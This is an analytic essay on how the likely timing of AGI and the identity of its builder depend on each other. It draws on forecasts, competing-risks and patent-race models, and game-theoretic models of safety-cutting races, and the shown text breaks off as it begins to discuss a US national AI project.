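# How AI timelines and the identity of AGI's likely builders influence each other

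## What the question is and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Several companies are trying to build it, and a small community of forecasters publishes estimates of when it will arrive. Most estimates give a date but no builder, although the two are hard to separate. If AGI arrives in 2027, it will probably come from a company that is already leading, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, because a newcomer would have only about a year to hire staff, buy chips and learn what the incumbents know. If it arrives in 2045, some of those companies may have gone bankrupt, new ones may have emerged, a government may have started its own programme, and somebody may have found a method that nobody is watching now.

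Who builds AGI also affects when it is built. A company with more money and chips may build it sooner, and one that stops to fix a safety problem may take longer.

### Terms

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions of AGI, ranging from doing most economically valuable work at human level, as in OpenAI's charter, to causing a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. Language models drafted most of this review from the research organisation RAND, and researchers checked it. The review also distinguishes a capability's first existence from its wide use and its effects on society, which can come much later. American factories, for example, saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they began to adopt it. The question of who builds AGI concerns the first of these stages, when a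 working system exists, even if only its makers know.

The concept of AGI has a vague boundary. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud that hikers walk into on a mountain. No single step takes them inside, but the cloud is still useful to plan around from below.

A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which somebody first builds AGI. Forecasters often quote only the median, the year by which they give AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, which leaves out most of the distribution. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his median was 2030 and he put at least a 10% chance on dates after 2050. His distribution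 put 28% of the probability in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Even one person's timeline covers several administrations, which might take quite different views on whether the state should be involved.

The *builder* is the company, government or joint project that first builds AGI. A *leading developer* is a company whose best model is the best in the world or close to it at the time. An *entrant* is a company or state that starts trying to build AGI after others have begun. A government can enter without doing the research. In a *government-led project*, the government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model, but the researchers may still work for a company.

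A *conditional forecast* is a probability given that something else happens, such as the chance of a Chinese builder if AGI arrives in 2035. Such forecasts are scarce. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander attributes this partly to logistics, since a prediction market has to refund every bet if the condition isn't met. Sarma and colleagues want more of them, because an official who is told only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell which decisions would raise or lower it.

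### What it takes to build AGI

Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks. Developers train them using software that repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the network gets better at predicting text or solving problems. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the *training compute*, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers have found that a model's error falls fairly regularly as compute and data grow, and developers have responded by training with more compute. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most advanced models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, a developer that kept its training compute constant for three years would need 125 times as much to match the most advanced models again.

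That many operations require specialised chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take "millions of chips, tens of billions of dollars (at least)", a remark quoted by Forethought. Each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws at least a kilowatt of electricity, so a million chips need at least a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The work also needs people who can keep a training run from failing across a vast number of machines, and who know which of many plausible ideas are worth the compute to test. People learn much of this by doing it, and comparatively few have done it. Money buys chips, electricity and expertise, but not straight away, because chip factories sell their output in advance, power plants take years to build, and experienced researchers may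 not want to move.

Possible builders differ in which of these they lack. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own data centres and have large profits to spend on more. OpenAI and Anthropic have the researchers but rely heavily on investors and on other companies' data centres. When well-known researchers leave to found a start-up, they bring the expertise but must persuade investors to pay for everything else. A rich government has money and can also speed up permits for power plants and claim chips ahead of private buyers. It mostly lacks staff who have trained such models, which is one reason a government-led project might be an arrangement with an existing company.

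China has engineers, money and a large power industry, but American export controls restrict its access to the best chips. Ord points out that this disadvantage in chips could reverse over time. By 2035 China would have had thirteen years under the controls to build its own chip industry, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could have cut the West off from its biggest chip supplier.

All this assumes that extending the present method is enough to reach AGI. Sarma and colleagues say this is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. People who think it is enough tend to expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while those who think AGI needs new ideas expect it in the mid-2030s to 2040s, or in the 2050s and later. If new ideas are needed, owning the most chips is less of an advantage, and a builder with the missing idea could come from outside the present leaders.

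### Causes and clues

Two easily confused relations connect the date of AGI with its builder. The first is causal. A richer builder can train larger models and run more experiments, so it reaches AGI sooner. Beliefs about the date also have effects, because investors who think AGI is near fund the companies trying to build it. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity and say that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent and may speed development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. For the same reason, they are wary of treating heavy investment as independent evidence that AGI is close. The firms that spend the most are often those that make the boldest predictions, and some may spend only because they fear a rival will get there first.

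The second relation is inferential. Learning who built AGI would be evidence about when it was built, though it would change nothing about the date. Some invented numbers make this clearer. Say that AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2035, and that the chance of a government-led project being the builder is 10% if it arrives early and 40% if it arrives late. Someone who has been cut off from the news for decades now hears that a government built AGI, and hears nothing else. By Bayes' rule the probability that it arrived late is

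$$P(\text{late} \mid \text{government}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

The news has raised the probability of a late date from 50% to 80%. Governments are more common among the late builders in this example because they needed time to get started, so the increase doesn't show that founding a government project delays AGI. A government that started tomorrow with a large budget might well bring the date forward.

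A shared cause can produce the same pattern. If AGI needs a new method, it will probably come later and is also more likely to come from an unfamiliar builder. Late dates and unfamiliar builders would then go together in people's forecasts even if neither affected the other. Alexander regards this kind of problem as a known flaw in conditional forecasting. Someone who asks whether the economy will go down if the Democrats win an election usually wants to know whether their victory would cause the downturn, and a conditional probability does not settle that. Likewise, "if China builds AGI, it will be after 2035" may be a good forecast without showing what would happen if China doubled its spending.

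### The four links

The causal part of the subject comes down to four links, two in each direction:

1. The builder's resources affect the date. More chips, electricity, skilled people and money should bring it nearer, though perhaps by less than their cost would suggest.
2. The builder's conduct affects the date. A leading developer can pause training, hold back a model or share its methods, and its rivals may or may not do likewise.
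3. The expected date affects resources. Investors, governments and researchers commit more to a project that they think will soon succeed.
4. The expected date affects incentives. It bears on whether a company or state wants to enter, to race, to cooperate or to stop.

The third and fourth links start from what people expect, which can be wrong. A mistaken belief in AGI by 2028 can raise as much money as a correct one. The third and first links together form a loop that could help a forecast come true, since belief in a near date raises money, the money buys chips, and the chips bring the date nearer.

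The fourth link is less predictable. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If companies took that advice, the forecast would have helped prevent what it predicted. If a government read the same forecast as a reason to hurry, the forecast could instead speed up AI development.

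### Why planners care

Most proposals for making AGI safe assume something about who will build it. Voluntary commitments, external evaluators working inside a company, and liability law all suit a private firm with customers, investors and a regulator. A defence ministry that trains a model in secret has no customers to lose, is hard to sue, and answers to the same government as the regulator, so a safety plan written for today's companies may fail if a state builds AGI.

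How much this matters depends on when AGI arrives. Ord expects that if AI has transformative effects in 2028, the major players will be the same as now, and the US president probably will be too. By 2035, a bubble could have burst and removed the overextended companies now in the lead, and nobody knows who would be in power. He concludes that people who take long timelines seriously should rely less on approaches tailored to present circumstances and spend less time following who is ahead. But a ten-year plan to prepare for a government-led project would be of little use if a company built AGI in 2027.

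### The present range of timelines

Timelines published in 2026 range from 2027 to mid-century and beyond. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026); in December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten years away. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast is 2050, conditional on most of the institute's panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists.

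These people are not all forecasting the same thing. Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). The institute's panel uses a numerical threshold, described by Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The system must outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it.

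The wording of a question about AI timelines can alone change the answer by decades. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large.

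The record of the past eighteen months favours the shorter estimates, or at least suggests that the longest ones are too long. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. However, these forecasts covered measures such as benchmarks and revenue, and nobody has a record of forecasting AGI itself.

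The shortest timelines have also moved quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. The jump to 2027 came less than three months later, mainly because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the jump depends largely on one uncertain estimate about one company.

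In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam objects that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks forecasters are right to move towards shorter timelines, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that timelines would lengthen if companies or governments agreed to slow down. Lifland and colleagues assume that no substantial deliberate slowdown happens, so their forecast of 2027 already depends on a guess about how the builders will behave.

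## Theory: how the date and the builder depend on each other

A competing-risks model describes the date and the builder of AGI together. Medical statisticians use it as the standard tool for studying when the first of several possible events happens and which one it is. For example, a heart patient who leaves hospital may be readmitted or may die. When the model is applied to AGI, each possible event is a different company or government building it.

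### Competing risks

Each possible event has a *hazard rate*, the chance per year that it happens, given that nothing has happened yet. Write $h_i(t)$ for the hazard rate of builder $i$ at time $t$. As Schmeller, Erdmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events*, set out for hospital data, the hazard of any event at all is the sum of the separate hazards. The chance that nobody has built AGI by time $t$ is then

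$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \sum_j h_j(u)\,du\right),$$

which comes from multiplying together the chances of getting through each short interval without a success. If AGI arrives at time $t$, the chance that builder $i$ is responsible is

$$P(i \mid \text{arrival at } t) = \frac{h_i(t)}{\sum_j h_j(t)}.$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. Today's leading developers, the incumbents, have a combined hazard of 10% a year throughout. Their challengers have 1% a year for three years, while they hire staff and build data centres, and 10% a year after that. If AGI arrives in the first three years, the chance that a challenger built it is 1/11, or 9%. If it arrives later, the chance is 50%. Averaged over all dates, the challengers' chance is 38.5%, which is much too high if AGI arrives in the first three years and too low if it arrives later.

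The challengers' prospects also depend on what the incumbents do. If the incumbents' hazard doubles to 20%, the challengers' overall chance drops to 20%, even though their own hazard stays the same. Schmeller and colleagues make this point about patients, for whom the probability of one kind of event depends on the hazards of all the others. News about AI developers in California can therefore change the estimated probability that the builder will be Chinese.

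These formulas keep hazard estimates consistent with each other, but the estimates themselves have to come from elsewhere. The heart-failure trial that Schmeller and colleagues use as their example recorded 663 deaths and 3,016 readmissions among 1,022 patients, so they could estimate hazards by counting events. AGI will be built for the first time only once, so its hazard rates are somebody's beliefs.

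### Whether an entrant brings the date forward

In the example, the median date is 4.8 years away with both groups at work and would be 6.9 years away without the challengers. Their entry brings AGI about two years nearer, provided that they bring their own resources. For example, a state that builds new chip factories and power plants would add its hazard to everyone else's. But a start-up that buys chips an incumbent would otherwise have bought reduces the incumbent's hazard while raising its own.

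To see what happens in that case, suppose there is a fixed stock of chips $C$, which $n$ equal builders share. Each has $c = C/n$ chips and a hazard of $k c^a$, where $k$ is a constant and the exponent $a$ describes how steeply the hazard rises with chips. The total hazard is

$$n \cdot k\left(\frac{C}{n}\right)^a = k\,C^a\,n^{1-a}.$$

Splitting the stock among four builders instead of giving it all to one doubles the total hazard if $a = 0.5$, halves it if $a = 1.5$, and leaves it unchanged if $a = 1$.

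This is only an illustration, and nobody knows the exponent. It would be below 1 if a builder with plenty of chips runs out of good ideas to test on them, or if four builders try approaches that a single builder would have rejected. It would be above 1 if AGI needs one training run too large for a quarter of the chips. The formula also treats the builders as independent, but four teams that have read the same papers and are trying the same idea have a lower combined chance of success than four independent teams.

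The exponent probably changes with size. In the economist Glenn Loury's work on patents, discussed below, a firm's hazard can rise faster than its spending at first and more slowly later. If AI research is like that, AGI arrives earliest when each builder has the number of chips that gives the highest hazard per chip. Merging two small start-ups could then bring AGI sooner, while merging two giants could delay it. How much sooner a merged national project would finish depends on where today's companies lie on this curve.

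The history of AI could offer some evidence about the exponent. If one laboratory has four times as many chips as another and is first to new results twice as often, the competing-risks formula implies an exponent of 0.5. If it is first eight times as often, the exponent is 1.5. But good researchers attract money for chips, so this comparison would attribute the researchers' effect to the chips. Cases in which a laboratory gained or lost chips for reasons unrelated to its research, such as a delayed data centre, would be better evidence. Even then, the exponent for smaller advances might not hold for AGI.

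### Patent races

These calculations hold each builder's effort fixed, but companies respond to their rivals. Economists have studied such responses in models of patent races, where the first firm to make an invention takes the whole reward.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, considers a number of identical firms. Each pays a sum at the start, and a larger sum buys a higher hazard rate. He proves that each firm spends less when it has more rivals, since it is less likely to win. The first invention nevertheless comes sooner. The expected wait is

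$$E[T] = \frac{1}{n\,h(x^*)},$$

where $x^*$ is the sum that each firm chooses to spend, and the increase in $n$ outweighs the fall in $h(x^*)$. For example, two firms with hazards of 10% have an expected wait of five years. If two more enter and all four cut back to 7%, it falls to about three and a half.

The proof assumes that when one firm spends a little more, the others cut back only a little (a stability condition). Loury also finds that too many firms enter, and that together they spend more than is best for society because they duplicate each other's work.

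A year later, *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changed the model so that firms pay running costs until one of them succeeds, as well as a fixed cost at the start. Each firm now spends *more* when it has more rivals. Extra rivals lower its chance of winning, but they also shorten the time it has to pay, and a firm that holds back is more likely to be beaten. With more firms, each spending more, the invention again comes sooner.

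AI developers have both kinds of cost. A company that builds a data centre pays for it whoever wins, while salaries and rented chips are running costs. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a new rival makes Anthropic or Google spend more. It more clearly predicts that an extra firm brings the date of AGI forward, at least where that firm brings extra money that can buy extra research. Neither proof covers the case where chips are scarce and a newcomer can only take them from other firms. Under the split-resources formula, a newcomer could then delay AGI. Weeds (1999) found another exception, for firms that can put off an irreversible investment. In one of the two equilibria of her model, two rivals invest later than a single firm would.

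A more basic objection is that these models ignore a firm's past work, so a company that has worked for ten years is no closer to success than one that has just started and spends the same amount. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, say that such a contest is not a race, because nobody can pull ahead. In their own model, a firm's hazard rate rises with experience, and a small head start can decide who wins.

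They suppose that the prize would cover the cost of one firm's research, but not of two firms' research if both carry on to the end. The firm that started first will also be the first to reach the point where carrying on is profitable even with a rival. After that it won't quit, so the rival, which would still lose money by carrying on, must. Both firms can foresee this, so the rival drops out at the beginning, even if its chance of winning was almost as good. The leader then works alone, and the invention comes later on average than if both had stayed.

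The result changes if a follower can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues add a preliminary discovery that a firm must make before it can work on the final invention. A lagging firm can jump ahead if it gets lucky at this stage, so it may have reason to stay in the race. If present methods are enough for AGI, firms accumulate experience with large training runs, and late entrants have little reason to continue. Someone who expects AGI to require a new method should expect more companies to stay in.

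Gilbert's survey *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) explains that a firm already earning money from an old technology gains only the difference between the new profits and the old when it invents a replacement. If the discovery is uncertain and would make the old product worthless, the incumbent invests less than a challenger does. A company with a profitable search engine may therefore have less to gain from AGI than a start-up has. But unlike the start-up, it can pay for the research out of its existing profits.

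Leaders may also relax. Gilbert describes simulations by Doraszelski in which a firm with a large stock of knowledge relies on its past work while a follower spends heavily to catch up. Under other assumptions, the leader spends more and the gap widens. Gilbert concludes that no theoretical prediction about competition and innovation holds under all these conditions. He adds that the number of firms and the pace of innovation are determined together, so treating either as the cause can be misleading. "More rivals, earlier date" is a reasonable default for AGI, but it assumes that firms are identical and have no history, which is far from true of the real ones.

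### Races that reward cutting corners

The patent models leave out safety. In AI, the firm that takes fewer precautions may finish first, and everyone may suffer if its system goes wrong. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses this with a simple game. Each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. If the winner chose safety $s$, its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity $e$, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

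The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it. Against this, it wins with probability $1/n$ anyway, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

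$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

When $\mu = 1$, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability. With maximum enmity as well, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams and 80% for five. If each team knows its own capability, these figures rise to 67% and 83%, because a team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks. In this game, more information and more teams generally increase the danger. But when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the danger, because a weak team is less likely to win.

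The game determines which team finishes first and how carefully, but not when. It supports the idea that the number of rivals and their hostility affect how they behave, but it can't show whether a near date would too.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) does include the distance to the goal. In its model, winning takes $W$ rounds of work. The players share some market revenue $b$ in every round, and whoever finishes first gets a much larger prize $B$. A safe player pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed $s$, but has a probability $p_r$ of losing everything in a disaster. In each round, others may also discover the unsafe player's conduct, in which case it earns nothing for that round. A third type of player starts out safe and then copies whatever its opponent did in the previous round. The model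 uses evolutionary game theory, so players tend to imitate those who have earned more rather than calculate the best strategy.

The best strategy depends on how the prize per round, $B/W$, compares with the revenue per round, $b$. In the main example, $B$ is 10,000 and $b$ is 4. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, or 25 times the revenue, so speed matters far more than revenue. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and players do better by protecting their revenue. When the risk of disaster is 60% and only the length of the race varies, unsafe players take over in short races and safe or copying players take over in long ones.

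For short races, a little algebra shows where the conflict lies. Two safe players each expect half the prize. Two unsafe players finish $s$ times as fast, so in the same time each can expect $s/2$ prizes, multiplied by the chance $1 - p_r$ of escaping disaster. Both are better off safe if

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

However, an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Imitation leads to safety only if safe players earn more against an even mixture of the two types, which requires

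$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

If cutting corners makes a player 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. At any risk between them, all players would be better off if they all played safe, but imitation leads them to cut corners. This range widens with more teams, because it is more likely that at least one team cuts corners and wins.

In long races where the risk is low, by contrast, players can be more careful than is best for their combined earnings, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking there. That advice does not apply well to AGI, because welfare in the model is the players' average payoff and the worst that can happen to players is losing their payoff. An AGI disaster could harm billions of people who never entered the race.

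The contrast between short and long races looks more robust. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a follow-up where some firms have more connections than others, again finds that the best collective behaviour depends on the length of the race. This helps planners, who need to know only whether the race is short or long, not the exact date. But the boundary also depends on revenue. If AI products become very profitable before AGI arrives, companies have more to protect, and a race of the same length would be more like a long one.

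### When nobody knows the distance

With published timelines decades apart, the companies can't know how many rounds are left. How much this matters differs from model to model.

The competing-risks formulas still hold, because they work with whatever hazards a forecaster believes. But a constant hazard is no longer plausible, because each year without AGI is evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose there is a 50% chance that present methods are enough, and that the hazard is 20% a year if they are and 2% if they are not. The average hazard today is 11%. After ten years without AGI, the chance that present methods are not enough has risen to 86%, and the average hazard has fallen below 5%.

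Firms in the patent models don't know the date either, but they know exactly how much their spending raises the chance of success at any given time. They therefore learn nothing from ten years of failure and keep spending at the same rate. Real investors would conclude that spending helps less than they had hoped, and some would leave. The proofs about extra rivals are therefore most believable over short periods, before anyone has learned much.

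Preemption requires firms to know far more. The follower quits because both firms can work out when the leader's position will become secure and reason backwards from there. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if rivals see each other's progress only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader reacts. Uncertainty about which method will work should weaken preemption further, since a company then can't tell that it is behind. This may be one reason start-ups keep challenging much richer companies.

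In the game by Armstrong and colleagues, the uncertainty that matters is about which team is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues remark that AI researchers know their own resources but not how hard AI is, which puts them close to the no-information case, the safest of the game's three information cases. It would follow that visible progress makes a race more dangerous when it shows which team is strongest. A forecast that AGI is five years away, with no builder named, wouldn't have that effect in the game.

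The assumption is harder to defend for the evolutionary model. Its players never need to estimate $W$ because they can copy whoever did well in completed races, but there are no earlier AGI races to copy from. Companies have to act on their own beliefs about the distance, and those differ. If one company thinks the race is short and cuts corners, while a rival thinks it is long and follows the copying strategy, the rival starts out safe and turns unsafe after one round. The company with the shortest timeline would then set the safety standard for competitors who disagree with that timeline. Han and colleagues did not test this, but they acknowledge that talk about how close AGI is could strongly influence the race.

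### How forecasts change the date

A simple equation helps to separate the ways in which a forecast can move the date. Let $f$ be the number of years until AGI that everyone expects, and $T$ the number it takes if they act on that expectation:

$$T = A + \beta f.$$

A positive $\beta$ represents the loop through investment, and a negative one represents caution.

Take $A = 5$ and $\beta = 0.5$. If everyone believes AGI is ten years away, it arrives in ten years. If everyone instead believes it is four years away, the extra money brings it in seven. The four-year forecast makes AGI arrive three years earlier but is still three years too early. A forecast can therefore have a large effect on the date without being *self-fulfilling*, meaning that it comes true because people believed it.

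If a small change in the forecast can cause a large change in investment, two different forecasts can both be self-fulfilling. For example, any forecast of less than six years might attract enough money to build AGI in five years, while any longer forecast might attract so little that it takes fifteen. Forecasts of five and fifteen years would then each come true if investors believed them. Even a forecaster who knew everything about algorithms would have to predict what investors will believe. A good track record would also be harder to interpret, because a persuasive forecaster might look as accurate as a perceptive one.

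Short forecasts can also delay AGI. Companies that raised money by promising AGI within three years, and haven't delivered, must return to investors who have seen the promise fail. If funding falls, hazards fall too and AGI arrives later. Caution can cause a delay before any promise has failed, because developers who think AGI is near may slow down. With $A = 15$ and $\beta = -0.5$, a ten-year forecast again comes true, but a warning that AGI is four years away delays it to thirteen. In practice the delay would depend on how many developers slowed down, since a pause by one leaves its rivals' hazards unchanged.

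A near date can also keep new builders out. An entrant might need three years to prepare and then have a hazard of 10%. If the incumbents' hazard is also 10%, there is a 26% chance that somebody builds AGI before the entrant is ready, and the entrant's overall chance of winning is 37%. If the incumbents' hazard is 50%, those figures become 78% and less than 4%. An investor who believes in very short timelines therefore has good reason to back a leading developer rather than a newcomer. Very long timelines also put investors off, because a prize twenty years away is worth little today. Entry should be most attractive when timelines are neither very short nor very long.

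States may care less about returns than about what a rival would do with AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the assumptions behind the view that a country should race: AGI is feasible soon, it would let whoever controls it dominate the others, it matters greatly who that is, and somebody else is racing or likely to. On this view the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In the paper's example, each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0.

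They reject that conclusion, partly because one country's choice affects the other's. If racing makes a rival much more likely to race, the realistic choice is between holding back, with a payoff of 3 for both, and racing, with a payoff of 2 for both, so holding back is better. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but think such certainty implausible. Writing in 2025, they also did not believe that an AGI race was under way. Their argument is more persuasive if each side can see what the other is doing, because restraint that a rival can't observe won't change the rival's choice. A government that wrongly expects a race may start one even if AGI is still decades away, and its rival's response will then seem to confirm the expectation.

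## Forecasting models: how the builder's budget moves the date

The theoretical models leave open how much a builder gains from having more money, but forecasts based on training compute have to estimate it. To predict when somebody will carry out a large enough training run, a forecaster must assume how much the largest run will cost in each future year and who could afford it. Few forecasts name the payer, but readers can infer the kind of payer from the amount. A start-up can raise $10 million for a training run, but $10 billion takes a very large company or very rich investors, and historically only governments have spent 1% of a country's output on a single technical goal.

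### The spending path in biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. It became the best-known AI forecast of the next few years. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms, using "biological anchors" such as the computation in a human brain, or in all animal brains over the course of evolution. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much anyone would pay for one training run. Her median date for when someone could first afford a large enough run was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

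In 2020 the most expensive published training run had cost about $1 million, and Cotra guessed that companies had spent $2–8 million on unpublished ones. She assumed a $1 billion run by 2025, with spending then doubling about every two years. Big technology companies could pay for much of this, since each held around $100 billion in cash and could borrow more. She based the ceiling on what a government could spend. From the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, she estimated about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years, then raised this to 1% a year for five years because AI would be worth more. If a whole project costs five times as much as its final run, that leaves 1% of one year's GDP for the run.

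Cotra's projected spending reaches this ceiling in the 2040s and then grows only as fast as the economy. Her median date of about 2050 therefore falls in a period when a single training run costs as much as a government's largest technical projects. Cotra doesn't name a builder, but her median date assumes either a government or a company that can spend as much as one.

Cotra's figure for 2025 was close. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run in data to the end of 2025, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. At the price she assumed for 2025, $4\times10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, that run would cost about $1.25 billion. Scott Alexander also finds, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that she was nearly right about spending and chip prices.

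Her estimate for algorithms was much further off. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, but the real figure was about 200%. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-based model had the same problem. Alexander reports that correcting its inputs moves its median date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

A different guess about spending could also have caused a large error. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put numbers from superforecasters in a 2022 tournament into Cotra's model. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run of 2024 was only $35 million, and their later forecasts implied that spending would double every 8.4 years. These inputs moved the model's median from about 2050 to about 2090. Spending explains only part of that shift, because the superforecasters also expected chip prices to fall more slowly.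 Still, careful forecasters disagreed almost thirtyfold about what a builder would spend within a few years, and actual spending was closer to the higher figure.

### Converting a budget into years

A short calculation shows what a larger budget is worth. It uses *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so that a method needing half the operations counts as twice the compute. Suppose AGI needs an amount $R$ of effective compute, a builder can pay $B$ for a run, a dollar buys $p$ today, and cheaper chips and better algorithms multiply that by $g$ each year. If the budget stays the same, the builder can afford AGI after $t$ years, where

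$$B\,p\,g^{t} = R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{\ln(R/Bp)}{\ln g}.$$

Multiplying the budget $B$ by ten reduces $t$ by $\ln(10)/\ln(g)$, provided that neither the original budget nor the larger one is already enough. The reduction doesn't depend on $R$, so people who disagree about how much compute AGI needs can still agree on how much sooner the extra money would bring it.

| Yearly progress | $g$ | Years saved by a tenfold budget |
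|---|---|---|
| Chips 1.3-fold, algorithms unchanged | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| Chips and algorithms 1.3-fold each, roughly Cotra's assumption | 1.69 | 4.4 |
| Chips 1.3-fold, algorithms threefold, roughly the recent pace | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Chips 1.3-fold, algorithms sixfold | 7.8 | 1.1 |

A rich builder gains most when technical progress is slow, because a poorer one then has to wait longer for the same training run to become affordable. At the rates of progress Cotra assumed, raising spending from $8 million to $1 billion was worth about nine years of technical progress. With algorithms improving as fast as they actually have, the same increase is worth about three and a half years.

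A lead matters even less while all budgets are growing. Epoch AI found in an earlier report that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. With algorithms also improving threefold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, a builder with ten times its rivals' compute is only eleven months ahead.

The calculation assumes that ten times the money buys ten times the chips, but a builder in a hurry may not be able to get that many when factories have sold their output in advance. It also assumes that every builder has the same algorithms. Leading developers spend much of their compute testing which methods work, and Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final training run as only the last step in a long and expensive process. A richer builder can try more ideas, so its algorithms may improve faster than its rivals' do. But a competitor that learns which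 ideas succeeded can avoid repeating the failed experiments and so needs a smaller budget.

### What a national project could add

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate what the US government could train by the end of 2027. They imagine a project that the government starts, that uses private companies' chips, and whose spending on compute reaches the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. They neither recommend nor predict such a project.

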